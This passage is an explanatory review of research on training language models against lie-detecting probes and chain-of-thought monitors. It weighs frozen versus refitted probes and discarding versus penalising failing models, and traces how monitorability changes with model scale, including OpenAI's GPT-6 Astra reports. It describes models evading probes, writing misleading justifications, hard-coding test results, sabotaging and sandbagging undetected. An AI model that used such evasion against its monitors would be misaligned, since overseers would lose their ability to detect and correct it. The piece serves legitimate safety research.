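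That doesn't explain why the text classifier, which never read activations, did more damage to the probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell the probe's choices apart encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads. The difference could also be due to chance, since they ran each version with only one random seed and warn that the results are noisy. With 100 test comments, the difference between 11% and 14% is three answers. If the AUROC figures come from the same 100 answers, the figure for held-out probes after training with the classifier has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its difference from the figure for one probe.

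The evaluation could also miss some toxicity. The text classifier that measured it had also labelled the probes' examples, so neither the classifier nor the probes would detect an insult that the classifier doesn't recognise.

### A penalty with gradients through the probe

The other experiment put the probe into the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × probe score

Here Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments, much as a developer might train one on unfiltered social media posts. Toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, whether the penalty used one probe or ten in turn. A stronger penalty made little difference. In a separate comparison using ten probes in turn, penalty strengths (λ) from 1 to 1,000 gave toxicity rates between 32% and 37%, against 40% with no penalty. Averaging the ten probes' scores instead gave rates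 between 36% and 42%.

The penalty's design may account for this weak effect. The training comments were fixed, so the model couldn't lower the probe's score by writing something milder. It could only change how it represented the same toxic words, which need not make its own answers less toxic. The prediction error also rewarded the model for predicting toxic text well, whereas nothing in the DPO experiment rewarded toxicity. The two experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the gradients.

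Training against a single probe lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty, while retrained probes scored 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so it can stay high even when a detector stops working at its existing threshold. Suppose two toxic answers score 0.9 and 0.7 and a harmless one scores 0.2. If training lowers these scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags anything. The developer would have to set a lower threshold using labelled answers from the changed model.

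### Probe readings as rewards

Wehner and Fritz cite an earlier success. *Linear probe penalties reduce LLM sycophancy* (2024), by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, reports that penalising a probe's predictions made language models less *sycophantic*, or less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Wehner and Fritz also cite reinforcement learning experiments by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes but not some more robust designs.

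FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, used deception probes in a more realistic setting, where models wrote code and could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected results. The probes had been fitted to other kinds of material. Some models evaded them through changes in their activations, and others wrote answers that justified the cheating. A strong enough KL penalty and a large enough penalty for detection produced honest models, as in the experiments that used a lie detector only to label data.

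Companies have begun to offer such training. In July 2026, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reported that the interpretability company Goodfire had opened a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models. Goodfire had used Silico to reproduce its own method, RLFR, in which probes supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Nanda had expected the developers of the largest models to avoid using model internals in training for some time, because their training systems are hard to change. A commenter objected that adding a probe's score to the reward looked simple, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter estimated that the work would take a few days.

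The same discussion raised reward models as a possible precedent, though they are weak evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for the state of its own activations. A reward model usually computes its score with a linear layer on its last activations, which makes it a kind of probe, and developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is a separate network, and like a frozen copy, it isn't updated by the training it scores.

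### Discarding a model instead of correcting it

MacDermott argues that a detector can be much more useful as a final check than as a training signal. Suppose 10% of developers' training ideas would produce an aligned model, one that wants what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developers train 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Discarding the failures leaves 18 models, half of them aligned.

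This is Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio of the pass rates is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after the test are even.

If the developers penalise failing the test during training, the 81 failing misaligned models in MacDermott's example move to nearby misaligned models that pass. All 100 models then pass, but only about 10 are aligned. The pass rates for aligned and misaligned models are both 100%, so their ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence of alignment.

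The advantage of discarding models depends on how easy the test is to evade. If training instead made a share f of those 81 models aligned, the aligned share of all 100 would be

(10 + 81f) / 100

This is above 50% when f is more than about 49%. Nanda's defence of training with internals is in effect that f may be high when the model has an acceptable alternative to breaking the detector. If so, penalising failure would work better than discarding the models that fail, and no models would be thrown away. But every model would pass whatever the value of f, so the developers would need a different test to find out whether f was high.

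Discarding models is also expensive. Only 18 in 100 pass, so the developers would need an average of between five and six training runs to get one passing model. They could save money by repeating only the last stage of training, but then every attempt would start from the same earlier model and keep any misalignment already in it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that the chance of success on the next attempt depends on how far back in training developers restart and what they have learned from the failure.

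And a check can't create aligned models. If only 1% of the training ideas worked, the same test would raise the aligned share to just 8%.

### Trying again until something passes

Repeated attempts don't weaken the test if each uses a fresh idea from the same list. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, whether it is the second attempt or the twentieth.

The result is different if the developers retry the same idea with new random seeds. Suppose the idea determines whether its models are aligned, and the seed determines whether each model passes. In ten attempts, a misaligned idea has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one passing model, and an aligned idea almost always produces one. If the developers stop at the first pass, the chance that their model is aligned is only about 15%.

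The test also gets weaker if developers use each failure to decide what to change next, because they are then searching for models that pass, as an optimiser does. The table assumes that aligned models still pass 90% of the time and that one idea in ten is still good.

| Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

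This search is much slower than training. Twenty failed attempts give the developers at most 20 bits about the test if they learn only whether each model passed. They could learn far more by studying why each one failed, which would help them fix the cause but also make it easier to fix only the symptom.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares repeated use of a detector to natural selection. In its example, a robot watches the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in anger, and repeatedly removes the angriest half of the population. Over many generations, people would evolve to process anger somewhere the robot doesn't look. If the robot removed people only once and evolution then stopped, the survivors really would be less angry. The paper concludes that developers may train against a detector if they do so once, at the end, and don't train new abilities afterwards.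 It also recommends keeping a copy from before that training and running safety tests on the copy, because its bad intentions would still be visible.

Selecting once among finished models works this way. But a single round of reinforcement learning contains many generations, because it involves thousands of updates and each one changes the model that writes the next answers. The untrained copy is a reliable guide only if training against the detector never makes a model worse. The author thinks it very unlikely that training would do so, but it could in principle. For example, a shop assistant's answers could become more false as training makes its tone less breezy.

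*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several ways to use a detector that fall between penalising what it flags and only checking the final result. Developers can close the loophole that a model exploited, leave the flagged answers out of training, or have a language model describe the misbehaviour and then train on a general principle that rules it out. According to the paper, a plain penalty is the option most likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect.

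Leaving flagged answers out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. The post cites an experiment in which researchers let one model learn to cheat, removed its cheating answers, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still cheated. Rejection sampling when the model is in use avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

### Should developers train on detectors at all?

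Goodfire wants interpretability to guide models during training. Its *Intentional Design* compares current practice to an open-loop control system, which gets no feedback as it runs. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. *Intentional Design* proposes a closed loop instead. Criticism of Goodfire's plans helped prompt Nanda's post.

The best-known objection comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and in 2025 called using a detector to steer training "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his argument, in which a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers use a technique T to examine M. Mowshowitz says they should train only on X, because they use T to discover misbehaviour, and training on T would teach the model to defeat it just when they need it most.

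John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on X as well. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he considers training on people's ratings of a model's answers uniquely terrible, because it solves some problems while rewarding bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice. He would prefer to understand a network's internal concepts well enough to write a goal into it directly. The post says this is probably not feasible and predicts that a model that kept learning would distort whatever developers had written into it.

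Nanda agrees with Wentworth that outputs and internals are both stand-ins for what developers want, but he concludes that neither should be ruled out in advance as a training signal. He thinks internals may reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also expects the risk to depend on what the model is being trained to do. Using internals to train a model to write tidier code would probably do little harm to a lie detector, but using them to train it not to cheat might harm the detector more.

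Bronson Schoen replies that everything depends on having a held-out detector. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and then the model's internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check, and the obvious possibility is that the internals have become misleading. He also expects companies to use any method that improves their products until someone proves that it causes evasion, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

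Nanda answers that "model internals" covers many techniques, and that one may keep working when another fails. For example, a nonlinear probe might still work after a linear one has broken. He says it would be easy to prove that evasion happens, and he would probably assign the project to a junior researcher. It would be harder to show that training had failed at its purpose or had broken a tool that mattered. He doesn't trust any current lie detector, so he isn't sure how much developers would lose.

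Nanda is right that breaking one probe needn't break the rest, but developers can't assume that the others survived, because different detectors often share blind spots. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that training on the chain of thought could be a reasonable tradeoff if other reliable methods remain, and that the real danger is having no reliable method left. Developers could also reverse Schoen's order, which goes from behaviour back to internals, by training on a detector that reads internals and holding back one that reads behaviour, as the phone maker would if it kept the specification sheets for the final check. But this works only for properties that people can recognise in the answers, and developers have most reason to want detectors of internals when people can't recognise the property there.

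### Frozen probes

For the same reason, Nanda prefers training against a frozen probe to training against one that developers refit, say, every 100 steps. If the probe is frozen, developers can probably still fit a new one after training.

One commenter questioned this, asking why the next change to a model's representations would be any different if a refitted probe could still read them after the first. Nanda replied that refitting puts much more pressure on whether the information can be read at all. A frozen probe stops exerting pressure once it can no longer read the information, whereas each refit renews that pressure.

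The evidence is thin but fits his view. When Wehner and Fritz trained models with frozen probes, probes retrained afterwards had AUROCs between 0.926 and 0.992. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary kept learning throughout training. New classifiers then recovered less information than they could from an ordinary encoder, but they still did better than guessing, so some of the information remained readable. The two teams used different models and studied different properties, and neither compared a frozen detector with a refitted one.

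### Keeping the reward away from what the detector reads

Byrnes accepts the case against using interpretability tools to train language models in the usual way, but he thinks the human brain does something similar and partly avoids the problem. His example is compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe that a faraway friend is suffering, so some innate part of the brain must be responding to activity inside a learned model of the world. That part of the brain acts as a detector, and its output is a reward.

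In Byrnes's simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to reward. The detector reads beliefs, but the reward it produces changes only desires, so learning doesn't directly alter beliefs to make the detector less accurate. In a language model, the same parameters encode both beliefs and desires, so a reward based on a probe can change what the probe reads.

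A frozen copy gives the shop assistant part of this separation, because training can't change the activations the detector reads. In both cases, though, the system can still learn a plan that escapes detection if one comes up by chance, as Byrnes acknowledges about his own design. He doesn't consider human compassion very robust either, since people often find ways around their own social reactions.

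Building the separation into a language model would be difficult. One commenter suggested *gradient routing*, which restricts each training signal to chosen parameters, so a detector's reward would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

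## Do larger and more capable models evade detectors more readily?

Most of the experiments described so far used language models with no more than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. A larger model has more room for alternative internal states and is usually better at finding answers that score well, both of which favour evasion. It also tends to represent concepts more clearly, which favours detection. These effects all increase with size, so an experiment that only compares sizes measures their net effect.

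### What changes as a model grows

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 activations at each layer and the 405-billion-parameter model has 16,384, so a linear probe leaves about four times as many directions unmonitored in the larger model. Small changes across many activations can also move a probe's score further in the larger model. If the activations vary independently and training can shift them all, shifting each by 1% of its standard deviation moves the score of an equally weighted probe by 0.64 standard deviations in the smaller model and 1.28 in the larger.

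A more skilled model may also produce more of the undetected false answers that reinforcement learning can reward. Suppose two models work as shop assistants, and the detector misses a false answer in 1% of the smaller model's attempts and 5% of the larger model's. If training draws eight answers to each question, about 8% of the smaller model's groups of eight will contain at least one undetected false answer, compared with 34% of the larger model's.

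Greater ability also helps a model do honest work, which can reduce the incentive to cheat. For example, a programming model that can fix most bugs gains little by altering the tests. This doesn't help the phone maker, because its assistant lies to please customers, not because the truth is hard to find.

### Comparisons between sizes

The early evidence came from studying flawed rewards rather than lie detectors. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability in several simulations, including one in which automated cars block the slip roads. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain level of ability, because they switched strategy.

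In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models of two sizes against learned reward models, with less worrying results. The larger model improved less, but the gap between its measured and true scores was about the same as the smaller model's. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

Later experiments with lie detectors have not shown that evasion rises steadily with model size. Cundy and Gleave repeated their reinforcement learning experiment on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using the same settings as for the 8-billion-parameter model. At every size, training with detectors that caught more than 90% of lies produced mostly honest models. With weaker detectors, the results varied too much to show a clear trend.

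The detectors did improve as the models grew. Their AUROC was 0.981 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.989 for 3 billion, 0.993 for 8 billion and 0.995 for 70 billion, although at 70 billion the researchers tested only the detector. Given a lie and a truthful answer, the detector ranked them in the wrong order about 19 times in 1,000 with the smallest model and 5 times in 1,000 with the largest.

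Cundy and Gleave point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel the advantage of a better detector. Suppose a better detector catches 97% of lies instead of 90%. The 58,500 training pairs then contain 1,755 undetected lies instead of 5,850. If a larger reward model needs only 30% as many examples to learn to recognise undetected lies, it can exploit the better detector as well as the smaller reward model exploited the worse one.

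The larger follow-up by Hollinsworth and colleagues gives mixed evidence. With the best detectors, undetected lies were rarer in larger models. But when two models lied without being instructed to, the detector caught a smaller share of the larger model's lies.

*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) used probes directly in the reward and found qualitatively similar results in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, although the models came from different families.

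The trend could still change at larger sizes. If evasion can appear as abruptly as Pan and colleagues observed, a flat trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

### Doing more without writing it down

Capability may matter more when the monitor reads a model's reasoning, because a more capable model can do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. Those tasks could include harder kinds of cheating than the altered tests in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

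*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for it, which are how much a model can do without a chain of thought and its *controllability*, or ability to shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects its models to become harder to monitor as it scales them up.

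The link with perplexity is one way size could matter, since larger models trained on more text usually predict text better. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. The evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, but we would expect it if models that predict text better can also work out more before writing the next word.

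According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the stronger one.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models' reasoning easier to monitor, even though the training didn't aim for this. The gains were much smaller when the training problems were hard. Tighter length limits during training also made the reasoning easier to monitor, whereas OpenAI's tests generally show better monitoring when a model writes more. These findings are compatible, because a limit during training can teach a model to use fewer unnecessary words, while a finished model that reasons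 for longer usually shows more of its work.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The evidence of evasion came largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers told the model to evade its monitors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests without such instructions, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it didn't close in every test. In one set of health questions, information the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning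 gave what looked like an independent justification.

A monitor given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on the earlier model, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. A monitor given everything generally did worse.

OpenAI measured controllability by taking ordinary test questions and adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. Long reasoning is harder to control, so this table covers only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 *tokens* (words and word fragments).

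| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests in OpenAI's later study. But Astra evaded monitors more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol when told to. It could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it completed some acts of sabotage that a monitor of its reasoning missed. In one evaluation, just learning about the monitor led Astra to write much less, which was sometimes enough to evade it.

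In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text. The risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. Monitoring protects less as the range of such tasks grows. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

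OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This could mean that it misbehaves less or that it is caught less often, and monitors with full access generally do worse on Astra. Checking the model's actions directly is more informative. In difficult hacking exercises with a planted, forbidden shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did.

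Even that result could overstate the improvement if Astra recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found mentions of being evaluated in the reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. Apollo therefore treated the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as weak evidence either way.

Later models have continued this trend. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI writes that its tests of unreleased models suggest that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

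### More capable monitors

Developers can also use stronger models as monitors, but a stronger monitor may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning.

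In OpenAI's earlier training run, by contrast, GPT-4o caught more reward hacks when it could read the reasoning, which often stated the plan openly. But if the reasoning contains a plausible excuse, a monitor that reads it may miss a hack it would otherwise have flagged. This may not explain the worse result in the AISI test. Exame reports that OpenAI's account gives neither a reason for that result nor the number of records.

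### Why successive products do not isolate size

GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than capability. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a looped Transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more computation without generating more text. The experts Fortune cited worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the design.

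OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in Astra's controllability, and fairly confident that training did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It observed that controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and was still investigating why when it released Astra.

Capability alone is an incomplete explanation, as the table's two middle rows show. GPT-6 Sol controlled its reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its best score on a test of finding software flaws was lower (66.3% compared with 79.1%).

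Training can also change a model's monitorability without changing its size. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes additional training that restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through other training, which in some cases included pressure from a monitor. The additional training also made undamaged models' behaviour easier to predict, both from their reasoning and with probes. More reinforcement learning does not always make models easier to control. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) found that training for better reasoning often made models worse at following instructions, especially in long answers, although it tested instructions in general and not only those about the reasoning.

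Differences in reasoning length alone can produce a gap in detection rates between models. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations when the reasoning is long and 40% when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If the old model writes long reasoning 80% of the time and the new one 30%, the monitor catches 80% of the old model's violations and 55% of the new one's. Comparing only chains of thought of equal length would remove this gap. But if the new model writes less because it is more capable, that comparison would hide a real effect of capability.

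To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare models that share an architecture, training data and training method, and measure the property without the detector. They could set the detector's true and false positive rates to be the same at every size, to learn whether larger models are better at exploiting a given rate of misses. Alternatively, they could fit the best available detector to each model. The result would then also include any advantage from clearer internal representations, and this second approach is closer to the choice a developer faces.
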